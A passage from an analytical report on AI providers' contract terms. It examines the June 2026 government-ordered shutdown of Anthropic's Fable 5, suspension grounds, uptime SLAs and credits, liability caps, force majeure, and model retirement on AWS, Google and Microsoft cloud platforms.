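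Anthropic has said publicly that it couldn't in practice check nationality, but it hasn't mentioned expense as a ground. This omission probably doesn't matter, because the terms don't require Anthropic to say which ground it relies on. In a dispute, though, Anthropic would need some evidence of what the checks would have cost.

**Risk to the service.** This ground requires Anthropic to have reasonably believed that there was a risk to the service or an attack on it. The affair began with a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and defeating a model's safeguards can plausibly count as an attack on the service. But Anthropic had just told the public that the reported bypass was minor, and a customer could cite that statement against it. Anthropic could argue instead that the risk came from the government, since defying the directive could have led to criminal charges. That would be a risk to Anthropic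 rather than to Fable 5, and accepting the argument would turn the clause into a general power to avoid legal trouble.

The cost ground is therefore the best basis in the contract for cutting off purely American customers. Legal prohibition is a reasonable fallback for the first few days. Anthropic would probably have won a dispute with the Ohio firm, even though the contract did not plainly allow a worldwide shutdown in response to a partial ban.

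Anthropic had less difficulty with the rest of the clause. The terms let Anthropic communicate with customers by posting on its website, so the statement of 12 June may have been enough written notice. Anthropic also met its duty to resume service promptly by restoring Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls.

A federal agency would have had a stronger claim than the Ohio firm if it had bought Fable 5 on the mid-2025 government version of Anthropic's terms. That version doesn't list legal prohibition or cost as a ground for suspension. The agency could have argued that Anthropic breached its contract by going further than the Commerce Department's letter required. Anthropic would have had to rely on the general rules that excuse a party from performing when events outside its control prevent performance.

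### If Anthropic had acted at 1pm

Anthropic would have been in a weaker contractual position if it had agreed to the government's first request. By its own account, at 1pm on 12 June it had received a phone call and a deadline but no order. Serving foreigners was still legal. If it had disabled Fable 5 by 2:30pm, it could not have justified doing so by citing a legal prohibition or the cost of a new legal restriction. It would have had to cite a risk to the service that it didn't believe was serious.

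Anthropic had a binding letter by 5:21pm. Its terms protected it better for obeying an order than for cooperating voluntarily, which creates an awkward incentive to wait for an order if a government would rather settle such matters by phone. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic held out for contractual reasons, and its public objections were about the evidence.

Anthropic could have tried to close the gap that evening by posting a new term under its faster route for "changes to law or regulation". But a letter to one company isn't obviously a change to the regulations, even though it changes what they require of that company, so customers could fairly have argued for the usual thirty days.

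### The same letter under OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would not let it suspend service because of cost. To suspend the Ohio firm, OpenAI would have to argue that the law in effect "required" it to, because the only practical way to obey the directive was to stop serving everyone. It could not invoke a Security Emergency either, because nothing in the firm's own use was dangerous.

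OpenAI would do better to describe the shutdown as an update to its services. Its update clause doesn't require a reason, so it wouldn't matter that the directive didn't cover Americans. The customer might then have a right to end the agreement, but no clear right to keep the model. OpenAI's published retirement policy also allows a faster timeline for "compliance concerns", which seems to fit this situation well.

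Google's wording fits best, because in August 2020 one of the exceptions to its notice duty covered changes to "avoid a substantial economic or material technical burden". Being unable to check the nationality of millions of users is a technical burden on almost any reading. Google would still need some right to make the change, since the wording only limits its duty to give notice.

### Claims and contract changes since June

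The customer lawsuit that drew most attention was against the government, not Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). In its complaint, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted.

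MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion as telling the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. If Legion was on Anthropic's standard terms, which don't promise any particular model, this overstates its rights. The claim may still be sufficient against the government, because a company can suffer real harm from losing access it was never guaranteed.

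No business customer appears to have sued Anthropic over the shutdown. A consumer lawsuit reported in the same week concerned usage limits on the $200-a-month Max plan, according to The Cryptonomist's *Anthropic AI subscription lawsuit* (2026). The absence of lawsuits isn't strong evidence that customers accepted Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's terms send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Many customers probably also decided that nineteen days without one model wasn't worth a legal fight.

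The shutdown doesn't seem to have led providers to rewrite their contracts either. Anthropic's suspension clause is unchanged and doesn't specify what happens when an order covers only some customers. Google's September change to its cloud terms dealt with breaches by customers, not government orders.

Anthropic has changed its practice more than its terms. It now works with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, and has promised to begin mitigations immediately in the worst cases. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement with the government as a "fragile truce". If the next warning leads Anthropic to pause a model voluntarily before any order arrives, the legal-prohibition ground will not cover the pause.

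## What an interruption costs the provider

No business customer appears to have sued Anthropic over the June 2026 shutdown, likely in part because there was little money to win. A provider that stops service may owe a customer a service credit if it promised a level of availability, and damages if it broke the contract, but the standard terms keep both small.

### Who gets an uptime promise

Most businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic have no service-level agreement (SLA). OpenAI wrote only that it "will be publishing SLAs" in a mid-2026 help page, *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* The "service credits" in OpenAI's published terms are prepaid balances, not compensation for downtime.

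Enterprise customers can buy a firmer commitment. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, as of July 2026, they pay upfront for at least 30 days of capacity on one dated version of a model and get a 99.9% uptime SLA. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI sells reserved capacity under a newer scheme, described in its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*.

Anthropic promises less, with ordinary requests getting "best-effort availability" as of November 2026, according to its *Service tiers*. An older Priority Tier "targets" 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it doesn't support Opus 5.5 or most other recent models. A customer would struggle to claim anything for a missed target. AWS also uses the verb "target" for reserved Claude capacity in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025).

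Google goes furthest, because its main terms commit it to providing its services in accordance with its SLAs, which makes them part of the contract (Google Cloud, 2025). The SLA for Gemini, Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, dated 30 June 2026, promises 99.5% uptime, or 95% for models that Google designates for "shorter availability". The 19 May version, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, promised 99.5% without that exception. Neither version covers Google's separate API for developers, which has its own terms, including the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026).

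| Offering | Uptime | Who can have it | Credit for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary API use | No published SLA | Any customer | None published |
| OpenAI, Scale Tier | 99.9% SLA | Enterprise customers, for models before GPT-5.6 | Depends on the customer's agreement |
| Anthropic, standard tier | Best effort | Any customer | None stated |
| Anthropic, Priority Tier | Target of 99.5% | Customers with an existing commitment | None stated |
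| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | 99.5% SLA | Any cloud customer | 10%, 25% or 50% of the month's bill |
| Google Cloud, "shorter availability" models | 95% SLA | Any cloud customer | 50% of the month's bill |

Providers tend to promise the least for their newest models. Google's SLA normally excludes previews, although Google Cloud (2026) clarified in May that using a preview component inside a finished service doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service. OpenAI sells faster processing at a premium, and according to its *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise agreements provide credits if responses are too slow. GPT-6 Astra has no such speed guarantee. Customers on new models, who are the most exposed to an emergency withdrawal, therefore often have no SLA.

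A large customer may be able to negotiate an uptime commitment backed by credits. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a financial services firm whose document-processing system went down for four hours and which had no right to a credit. The firm later obtained a 99.9% uptime commitment, with credits worth 30 days of fees for any breach. Redress Compliance sells help with such negotiations, so this example is probably one of its better results.

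### How 18 days offline can earn no credit

Google calculates monthly uptime like this:

uptime = (minutes in the month − minutes of downtime) ÷ minutes in the month

In a 30-day month, a promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3 hours 36 minutes, and 95% allows 36 hours.

Fable 5 was off for 18 of the 30 days in June 2026, or 25,920 of 43,200 minutes. Its availability for the month was (43,200 − 25,920) ÷ 43,200, or 40%, far below every figure in the table.

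Google Cloud credits customers a percentage of the month's bill when uptime falls below 99.5%. The credit is 10% if uptime is at least 99%, 25% if it is at least 95% but below 99%, and 50% if it is below 95%. A customer who pays by usage isn't billed for requests the model never answered, so an outage also reduces the bill on which the credit is based. If a customer that normally spends $100,000 a month on one Gemini model can use it for only 12 days (40% uptime), the bill is about $40,000 and the credit is at most $20,000, which the customer can spend only on the same Gemini service. If the model were off all month, the customer would get no credit because there would be no bill.

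The customer may not get even the $20,000, because Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail with an error code in the 500s for at least five minutes in a row. Those codes indicate a server failure. A server that no longer offers a model would usually return a code in the 400s, such as 404 for "not found", which indicates a problem with the request. Whether a withdrawal counts as downtime may therefore depend on which code Google's servers return.

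The definition of a valid request may also exclude requests for a withdrawn model. A valid request must follow Google's documentation and be one that "would normally result in a non-error response", but a request for a withdrawn model normally results in an error. A customer could reply that "normally" means before the withdrawal, since otherwise Google could make requests during any outage invalid by announcing that the outage was permanent. That argument is reasonable for a sudden withdrawal but weak for a model that Google retired on a date it had published months earlier.

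Google also measures errors across the whole service rather than for each model. If a customer sends 4% of its requests to the withdrawn model and the rest to other Gemini models that work, the error rate stays below 5%. It also stays below 5% if the customer quickly redirects its software to another model. The customer must also send Google log files showing the downtime within 30 days of becoming eligible for the credit, and one that changed models on the first evening would have few failures to show.

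The SLA's exclusions don't name suspensions, legal orders or retirements, but they cover many of the same cases. The SLA excludes errors that result from violations of the agreement, which covers a customer whom Google suspended for misconduct. It also excludes errors "caused by factors outside of Google's reasonable control". That would include a binding government order, but probably not Google's own decision to withdraw a model it considered dangerous. For a voluntary withdrawal, the customer's main difficulty is therefore the definition of downtime.

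Withdrawing one model may have little effect on a provider's reported availability. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the Claude API had 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to 26 August, which is less than 12 hours of downtime, even though that period included all 19 days of the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic evidently counted the API as working because its other models were still available. An SLA based on that measure would have given Fable 5's customers no compensation for the withdrawal.

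A Scale Tier customer is in a stronger position because it pays upfront for a specific model version. In July 2026 a unit of GPT-5.5 capacity cost $750 a day, so the 30-day minimum came to $22,500. If OpenAI switched the model off for 18 of those days, the customer would have paid $13,500 for capacity it couldn't use. It would have a good case for getting that money back, regardless of its agreement's terms on credits.

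Google's credits are the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for missed uptime. A customer whose losses exceed the credits would do better to claim for a different breach, such as Google's failure to give twelve months' notice before discontinuing a service. The SLA doesn't replace the remedies for that breach, but the general limits on liability still apply.

### The limits on damages

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit liability in two stages. They exclude certain kinds of loss altogether, then cap the total for whatever remains.

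Under the May 2025 agreement, neither OpenAI nor the customer is liable for indirect or consequential damages, "including lost profits". Liability is capped at the total the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event that caused it. ConductAtlas captured the same exclusion in the agreement in force since January 2026, and its machine-written summary also lists a twelve-month cap.

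OpenAI's exclusion probably covers the profits lost by a business that builds on a model, even if the exclusion applies only to *indirect* lost profits. A customer might argue for that narrower reading because OpenAI lists lost profits as an example of indirect damages. But the profits such a business loses come from dealings with its own customers, and lawyers usually treat those profits as an indirect loss.

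Anthropic also caps liability at twelve months' fees, but excludes more types of loss. Its exclusions include lost revenue, contracts and goodwill, and "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services". The last exclusion matters a great deal when a provider withdraws a model, because a buyer's most obvious claim when a supplier fails to deliver is for the extra cost of buying the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement doesn't expressly exclude that cost, so an OpenAI customer could try to recover it as a direct loss.

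Anthropic's cap is also less precise, because it is based on fees paid "in the previous 12 months" without specifying when that period ends. If it ended when an arbitrator made an award, the cap for a customer that had left Anthropic would shrink every month and reach zero after a year. The more sensible reading is that the period ends with the event that caused the loss, as it does in OpenAI's agreement.

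Both companies make exceptions to these limits. OpenAI removes the exclusion and the cap for a party's gross negligence or willful misconduct. It also removes the cap for indemnities (promises to cover the cost of certain lawsuits by outsiders). Anthropic makes an exception only for indemnities.

The indemnities don't help a customer whose product has stopped working, because both companies cover only claims that their services infringe intellectual property. Suppose a hospital sues a software firm because the firm's scheduling assistant failed when OpenAI withdrew the model behind it. The firm has to pay for its own defence. If the hospital also sued OpenAI, the firm might have to cover OpenAI's costs, because OpenAI's customers give it an uncapped indemnity against claims "related to" their applications. The wording has no exception for failures caused by OpenAI's own breach, though a tribunal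 would probably hesitate to apply the indemnity in that case.

Anthropic has "no liability" for a suspension on one of its listed grounds, so the cap doesn't matter. If it suspends without such a ground, the general limits on liability still apply. A customer might also claim that late notice, rather than the suspension itself, caused some of its loss. That would be hard to prove, since Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice.

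The liability limits are stricter for previews. Anthropic caps its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement", wording that on its face overrides even the exception for willful misconduct.

Google Cloud likewise caps liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the twelve months before the event. For free services, the cap is $5,000, according to ConductAtlas.

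### A $10 million loss

Suppose a company has built its only product on a generally available model. It pays $100,000 a month for usage, so it has paid $1.2 million over the past year. The provider withdraws the model overnight. Before the company can replace it, it loses $10 million in profit and spends an extra $300,000 on a similar service elsewhere.

If the contract allowed the withdrawal, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owes damages. OpenAI might establish this by showing that the withdrawal was a permitted update, and Anthropic by showing that it had grounds for a suspension.

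Even if OpenAI broke the contract, the $10 million is excluded as lost profit. The company can claim the $300,000, which is well below its cap of $1.2 million. It recovers about 3% of its total loss.

If Anthropic broke the contract, the company would recover less, because Anthropic's terms exclude the cost of a substitute as well as lost profit. The company paid by usage, so it has no prepaid fees to recover either. It may have a few direct losses that the terms don't exclude, such as staff time spent dealing with the shutdown, but it would recover little or nothing, far below the $1.2 million cap.

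Google Cloud's terms also cap the company's recovery for the withdrawal at $1.2 million, which is 12% of its lost profit. Even that figure rests on the generous assumption that the company can claim lost profit at all.

Now suppose the company is two months into its first contract. It has paid $200,000, so its claim against any of the three providers is capped at that amount. The OpenAI claim falls from $300,000 to $200,000, and the Anthropic claim remains close to zero.

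| What happened | OpenAI, after a year | OpenAI, after two months | Anthropic, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract allowed the withdrawal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary breach | $300,000 | $200,000 | Little or nothing |
| Breach of OpenAI's security commitments caused the withdrawal | Up to $1.2 million | Up to $200,000 | No equivalent exception |
| Gross negligence or willful misconduct | Up to $10.3 million | Up to $10.3 million | Little or nothing, unless the law overrides the limits |
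| The model was a preview | $0 | $0 | At most $1,000 |

The cap depends on what the customer has paid, not on what it has committed to spend. After two months, a new customer that paid for a full year in advance would have a cap of $1.2 million, while one that pays its invoices a month late might have a cap of only $100,000. Long-standing customers have a higher cap even if the model is new, because their earlier payments for other models also count. A start-up that signed up for a newly launched model and lost access within days would have almost no claim.

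### Ways past the limits

Breach of OpenAI's documentation warranty is the easiest to allege, because the customer can point to the published notice periods or, on Scale Tier, to the 99.9% figure. OpenAI's 2023 terms expressly disclaimed any promise that service would be "uninterrupted". The 2025 agreement dropped that word, which helps the customer slightly.

But the warranty only gives the customer a claim. The exclusion of lost profits and the cap also apply to a breach of warranty, so the customer in the example would still recover $300,000.

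To recover the $10 million, the customer would have to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct. Tribunals are often reluctant to treat a decision to break a contract as willful misconduct unless the conduct was seriously wrongful in some other way. The customer could argue that OpenAI chose to switch the model off, had no right to, and knew that businesses depended on it. But most deliberate breaches of contract fit that description, so accepting the argument would leave the cap protecting OpenAI against little more than accidents.

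OpenAI's reason for withdrawing the model would therefore matter. If tests had shown that the model could help people build weapons, the customer's argument would be very weak. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had guaranteed the model until December but switched it off in June to free computing power for a bigger customer. Even then, a tribunal might decide that OpenAI was simply pursuing its commercial interests and that the cap was meant to cover this kind of dispute.

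Gross negligence may be the more promising argument after a safety withdrawal, because the customer can criticise the launch rather than the shutdown. The customer would claim that OpenAI released the model without tests that any careful developer would have run, and that this made the withdrawal necessary. It would need evidence of an extreme lack of care, since failing to find a subtle flaw isn't enough. The more serious the provider says the danger was in order to justify the withdrawal, the harder it is to explain why it released the model.

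If OpenAI breaches the security commitments in its agreement, the exclusion of lost profits no longer applies, although the cap still does. Suppose intruders got into OpenAI's systems because it had ignored its own security measures, and OpenAI withdrew a model as a result. The customer in the example could claim its lost profit up to $1.2 million, four times what it could recover for an ordinary breach. It would have to show that the security failure caused the withdrawal. It couldn't make this claim if OpenAI withdrew the model because the way it was trained had made it dangerous.

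Anthropic's terms have no exception for deliberate or reckless conduct, so its customers would have to rely on laws that limit liability exclusions regardless of the contract.

A customer could instead ask a court to order Anthropic to restore access, because the cap applies only to damages. It could argue that it needs the order because the contract leaves it almost no damages. That might work if Anthropic had suspended one company by mistake, but a judge is much less likely to order Anthropic to switch a model back on if Anthropic has credible evidence that the model is dangerous.

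### When events are outside the provider's control

OpenAI has another defence in its force majeure clause. The clause excuses failures "resulting from conditions beyond Customer's or OpenAI's reasonable control" and lists "governmental action" as an example, which plainly includes an order to withdraw a model.

The force majeure clause might protect OpenAI where its suspension clause doesn't, such as when an order covers only foreigners but OpenAI shuts out Americans too. Under the suspension clause, the law must *require* the suspension, but under the force majeure clause, the failure need only *result* from governmental action. Shutting out everyone could fairly count as a result of the order, at least until OpenAI had had time to build a way to check nationality.

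Informal pressure is harder to classify. If a minister phoned OpenAI and asked it to withdraw a model, the call might count as governmental action in the ordinary sense. But the condition must also be beyond OpenAI's reasonable control, and a company can normally refuse a request. OpenAI could say it had no real choice only if the call carried a credible threat, such as prosecution or an order within hours.

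OpenAI would find this defence much harder to establish if it withdrew a model on its own initiative. It could argue that outsiders' discovery of a way round the model's safeguards was beyond its control. The customer would reply that OpenAI designed both the model and the safeguards, and that a company is supposed to bear the risk of defects in its own product. OpenAI also chose to withdraw the model when it might have added a filter or restricted the riskiest uses instead. If no lesser measure could have worked, the defence would be stronger but still doubtful.

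Force majeure also only excuses OpenAI from liability. It doesn't give OpenAI the right to keep charging for capacity it isn't providing.

Anthropic needs this defence less after a government order, because its suspension clause already excludes liability for suspensions on the legal and cost grounds. Anthropic, too, would find a voluntary withdrawal harder to defend.

### Damages or lost customers?

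The damages owed to a customer on standard terms are small compared with the revenue the provider earns from that customer. In the example, OpenAI would probably owe $300,000 once, and only if the withdrawal breached the contract. If the customer left for good, OpenAI would lose $1.2 million a year. Anthropic would lose the same revenue and owe almost nothing in damages.

The provider loses some of that revenue immediately. Eighteen days without usage costs it $60,000 in fees from this one customer, unless the customer moves to another of the provider's models. Many customers would move, so withdrawing one model costs a provider much less than shutting down completely.

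An emergency withdrawal affects all customers at once, so their claims could add up. If every business customer reached its cap, the provider would owe roughly a year of its revenue from them. This is very unlikely, because most customers would have only modest direct losses and many would have no claim, since the contract allowed the withdrawal. Both companies also bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration. OpenAI groups similar claims if at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file them within 90 days. This would make small claims cheaper to bring, but each customer would still have to prove its own loss.

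The greater financial risk for OpenAI is a finding of gross negligence, because one customer could then recover $10 million and others could use the same evidence. But the finding would concern OpenAI's carelessness in releasing the model, which leaving the model running wouldn't undo.

The number of customers a withdrawal would drive away is harder to measure. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) suggests that reliability may become critical to how enterprises choose a platform. It notes that Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for enterprise services. Yet Anthropic stopped selling the only tier for which it published an uptime target, so it evidently believes customers will buy Claude without such a target. Customers who tolerate frequent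 short outages may react differently to losing a model for weeks, because they can't simply wait and try again.

Even so, under standard contracts, lost business seems to be a larger deterrent than contractual liability. Liability could matter more when a customer has negotiated a guaranteed model, generous service credits and a liability cap of several years' fees, especially if the provider has a few very large customers on such terms.

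A provider must also consider what it could owe if it doesn't withdraw a dangerous model. The liability caps bind only its customers. If a model helps criminals shut down the computers of a hospital that has no contract with the provider, the twelve-month cap wouldn't apply to the hospital's claim. The hospital would still have to prove that the provider was legally responsible, which could be difficult. It would be much easier if the provider knew of the danger and left the model running to avoid upsetting its customers.

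## Models sold through cloud platforms or as downloadable weights

Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models through the cloud company that already stores their data, not from the developer. The cloud company has its own contract and retirement dates, and it usually runs its own copy of the model. The developer may therefore be unable to switch the model off without the cloud company's help.

### Who sells the model and who runs it

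Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, in a copy from June 2026, names Anthropic as the seller of Claude there. A customer using Claude on Bedrock therefore has one contract with Anthropic for the model and another with AWS for the account and the platform. The customer pays AWS, normally at Anthropic's rates.

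Google's Vertex AI platform works much the same way. Under Anthropic's service-specific terms, AWS and Google host and manage Claude on their platforms, and Anthropic can access a customer's instance there only for safety reviews of Covered Models. Anthropic takes no responsibility for the platforms and warns that changes to them "may materially impact" a customer's use of Claude.

Microsoft isn't on Anthropic's list of hosts, and in June 2026 it listed Claude among the models that partners sell through its marketplace. Anthropic therefore probably runs Claude for Microsoft's customers itself and could switch it off directly. The same may be true of Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) offered alongside Bedrock when Fable 5 launched.

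Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself, so the customer's contract is with Microsoft. OpenAI's Services Agreement, including its Security Emergency clause and five-day exit right, doesn't apply to that purchase. If the model becomes unavailable, the customer has a contract claim only against Microsoft.

AWS has offered OpenAI's leading models more recently. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 8 September that Astra runs on Bedrock's own inference engine. The June list names AWS as the seller of OpenAI's models, but it then covered only OpenAI models with downloadable weights. OpenAI may be the seller of Astra, so a buyer should check the terms linked from the model's page.

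| Route | Seller of the model | Who runs it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS; Anthropic through AWS |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Anthropic | Google | Google; Anthropic through Google |
| Claude on Microsoft's platform | Anthropic, through Microsoft's marketplace | Probably Anthropic | Probably either company |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's platform | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
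| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | AWS or OpenAI | AWS | AWS |

### When AWS can discontinue a service or suspend a customer

The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated on 1 June, lets AWS change or discontinue any service. AWS must give 12 months' notice before discontinuing "a material functionality" that is generally available and that the customer is using. It can act faster if necessary to "address an emergency, or risk of harm to the Services or AWS", deal with an intellectual property problem or comply with the law, but it must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

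The agreement's main text doesn't define an emergency. On the most natural reading, "to the Services or AWS" limits only "risk of harm", so an emergency that threatens outsiders would qualify. On that reading, AWS might be able to immediately remove a model that helped criminals break into hospital computers. A customer might argue that the emergency must also threaten AWS, but the comma makes that reading harder to support. AWS therefore has clearer wording for withdrawing a dangerous model than Anthropic has in its own terms.

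AWS can no longer cite cost as a reason to give less than 12 months' notice. The AWS (2022) agreement waived that requirement if giving the notice was "economically or technically burdensome", but the 2026 text has no such exception. AWS therefore can't shorten the notice to free servers for a newer model.

However, the 12-month promise may not cover Claude. AWS's service terms, in a copy from May 2026, classify other developers' models as "Third-Party Content", and the disclaimers in its customer agreement list that content separately from "the Services". AWS could therefore argue that Bedrock is the service and Claude is only content on it. A customer that uses Bedrock solely for Claude could reasonably reply that access to Claude is a material functionality of Bedrock, but the labels in AWS's terms support AWS's reading.

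AWS may suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". It may also do so if the use could disrupt its systems, create liability or be fraudulent, or if the customer is in material breach, behind on payments or insolvent. The security ground expressly covers risks to third parties, which avoids the doubt in Anthropic's clause about risks "to" and "from" a service. But, like OpenAI's Security Emergency, it depends on how the customer or its end users use the service, so it doesn't fit a flaw present in every account. A suspended customer owes any fees AWS bills for the suspension period and gets no service credits.

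AWS can end the whole agreement without a reason on 30 days' notice. It can also do so immediately if it loses a partner whose technology it uses, or to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms would not let them rely on a request alone. AWS could lawfully cut off a customer under its contract because officials asked it to, before any order arrived. But this would end the whole agreement, so the customer would lose its databases and websites as well as the model.

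AWS can also change the agreement faster than the developers can change theirs. A revised version takes effect as soon as AWS posts it, so AWS could in principle add a broader withdrawal clause on the day it needed one. Anthropic must normally wait thirty days for its changes to take effect.

### Microsoft's emergency retirement

Microsoft comes closest to explicitly providing for the emergency withdrawal of a model. In a May 2026 copy of its lifecycle policy, it reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has "compliance or security issues". The policy sets no minimum notice for such a retirement and refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details.

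A model that leaked one company's data to another would clearly have a security issue. It is less clear that a model has one if it works as designed but gives useful advice on making a weapon. Microsoft would argue that "security" includes public security, and a customer would argue that in a cloud contract it means only computer security. Microsoft has the stronger argument when the danger is that the model could help with cyberattacks.

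A policy page may not bind either side, so the contract behind it matters. In older versions of its Azure terms, Microsoft promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, except for security, legal or system performance reasons. Older versions of its online subscription agreement let it suspend customers for reasons such as non-payment or a breach of its acceptable use policy. Under that agreement, a suspension normally applied only to the minimum necessary part of the service and lasted only as long as the problem did, which is a narrower power than AWS's.

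### Retirement dates on three clouds

The clouds publish their own retirement rules for other developers' models.

| Cloud | Minimum life | Notice before retirement | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months | Six months | None |
| AWS, models launched since then | A date on each model's page, where applicable | Six months for most, 45 days for others | One OpenAI model follows OpenAI's policy |
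| Google's Vertex AI | None stated | About six months for most Claude models | None |
| Microsoft | 18 months for a full release, less for some | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Compliance or security issues |

Cloud platforms sometimes give less notice than these rules suggest. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice, but on 10 October 2026 AWS gave 34 days' notice for several old Claude models in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists Claude 3 Opus as deprecated on 30 June 2025 and shut down on 1 August, a similarly short interval. Google's contractual twelve-month notice period probably doesn't apply, because it covers only the services, features and products listed in Google's terms.

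Microsoft's 18-month period also has exceptions. Its June schedule gave GPT-5.5 only a year, from April 2026 to April 2027, and labelled every Claude model a preview, so customers could expect just 30 days' notice.

Providers can therefore retire the same model on very different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own API on 28 October 2025. Google kept it until 19 February 2026, and AWS scheduled it to run in three Asian regions until 13 November 2026. A cloud platform may also retire a model before its developer does. In June, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date, but to keep GPT-5 until February 2027, almost two months after OpenAI's.

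Customers with fine-tuned models have more reason to compare cloud platforms. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own.

The retirement date that applies is the seller's or host's, not the developer's. AWS's *Model lifecycle* states that for Bedrock "only the dates on the model card apply". AWS may withdraw a model that is nearing retirement from a customer that hasn't used it for 15 days, so a company could lose a model it keeps as a backup. Under the older rules, the developer may also raise the price for at least the model's last three months.

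### Can the developer make the cloud stop?

The contracts between developers and cloud providers are private, but some of their terms can be inferred from public documents. The Bedrock terms that Anthropic (2024) published in September let it "require that AWS suspend" a customer's access to some or all of the services. The Vertex terms that Anthropic (2024) published in March let it require the same of Google.

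A contract between Anthropic and a customer can't bind AWS or Google, but Anthropic is unlikely to have claimed a power to "require" suspension from both companies unless its agreements with them contained one. The word "require" was probably deliberate, because Anthropic promised only to "request" that the cloud provider resume service.

The current evidence is weaker because the August 2025 version of the Bedrock terms drops the reference to AWS and provides only that "Anthropic may suspend" access, as Anthropic's standard terms do. Anthropic may have wanted the same wording however its models are sold, and its power over AWS may be unchanged. Both versions use the same grounds for suspension as the standard terms, so Anthropic needs one of those grounds even if AWS must follow its instructions.

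The link to the developer's terms is much clearer for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS states that this model follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the "exceptions for safety or compliance", and has no separate minimum life on Bedrock. If OpenAI retired it overnight for safety reasons, a Bedrock customer couldn't rely on a longer commitment from AWS. GPT-6 Astra has no such rule. In its document *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS promises at least six months' notice and no retirement before 8 September 2027, so it evidently agreed different arrangements for the two OpenAI models.

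Microsoft has hinted at something similar, warning in April 2026 that model providers "might retire models on an accelerated schedule with shorter notice periods", according to a copy of its retirement page on another site. It is unclear from this whether Microsoft has to follow such a schedule.

Smaller developers have sometimes written plainer terms. The April 2024 Bedrock terms of Stability AI, which makes image generators, let it change, suspend or terminate its services without notice to "address or prevent an emergency". It can do so even without misconduct by the customer or a threat to the service. Anthropic could have used similar wording in its own Bedrock terms.

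### The developer wants it gone today

Suppose a logistics company uses Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model will remain available until at least 1 September 2027, and customers will get at least six months' notice before it is retired. Suppose also that AWS sells reserved capacity ("provisioned throughput") for the model, and that the company has committed to spending $50,000 a month on it from January to June 2027.

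In a hypothetical case, Anthropic discovers on 1 March that the model can help people design a dangerous pathogen, and asks AWS to remove it that day. With an ordinary retirement announced on 1 March, the customer could use the model until 1 September.

Anthropic can't shut the model off itself, because AWS runs it. If Anthropic has a right to require suspension under its private agreement with AWS, AWS must comply or breach that agreement. Otherwise, Anthropic has to persuade AWS to suspend the model. It would probably succeed, since few companies would want to keep selling a model whose maker had just called it dangerous.

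The company could then complain to both sellers. It would have a good argument against Anthropic that no ground for suspension applies, but it would recover little because of the limits on damages.

The company would cite the 1 September date against AWS. AWS would reply that the retirement page isn't a contractual promise and that it supplies everything "as is". If the 12-month clause applies, AWS can rely on the exception for emergencies. Even if AWS were wrong, the company would struggle to recover damages, because the agreement excludes liability for "unavailability", apart from any service credits.

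The reserved capacity is the harder problem. By 1 March the company has paid $100,000 and has $200,000 left to pay. AWS makes these commitments "noncancellable" and charges for the full term, even if the customer ends the agreement. Read literally, these terms require the company to pay the remaining $200,000 for a model it can't use.

A customer could reply that the sentence deals with customers who change their minds, not with AWS taking the model away. AWS's terms for reserved capacity on Redshift, its database service, promise a pro rata refund of any upfront fee if AWS discontinues the type of capacity the customer reserved. That shows AWS thinks such refunds are reasonable, but it also helps AWS's case, because AWS knows how to promise a refund and didn't do so for Bedrock.

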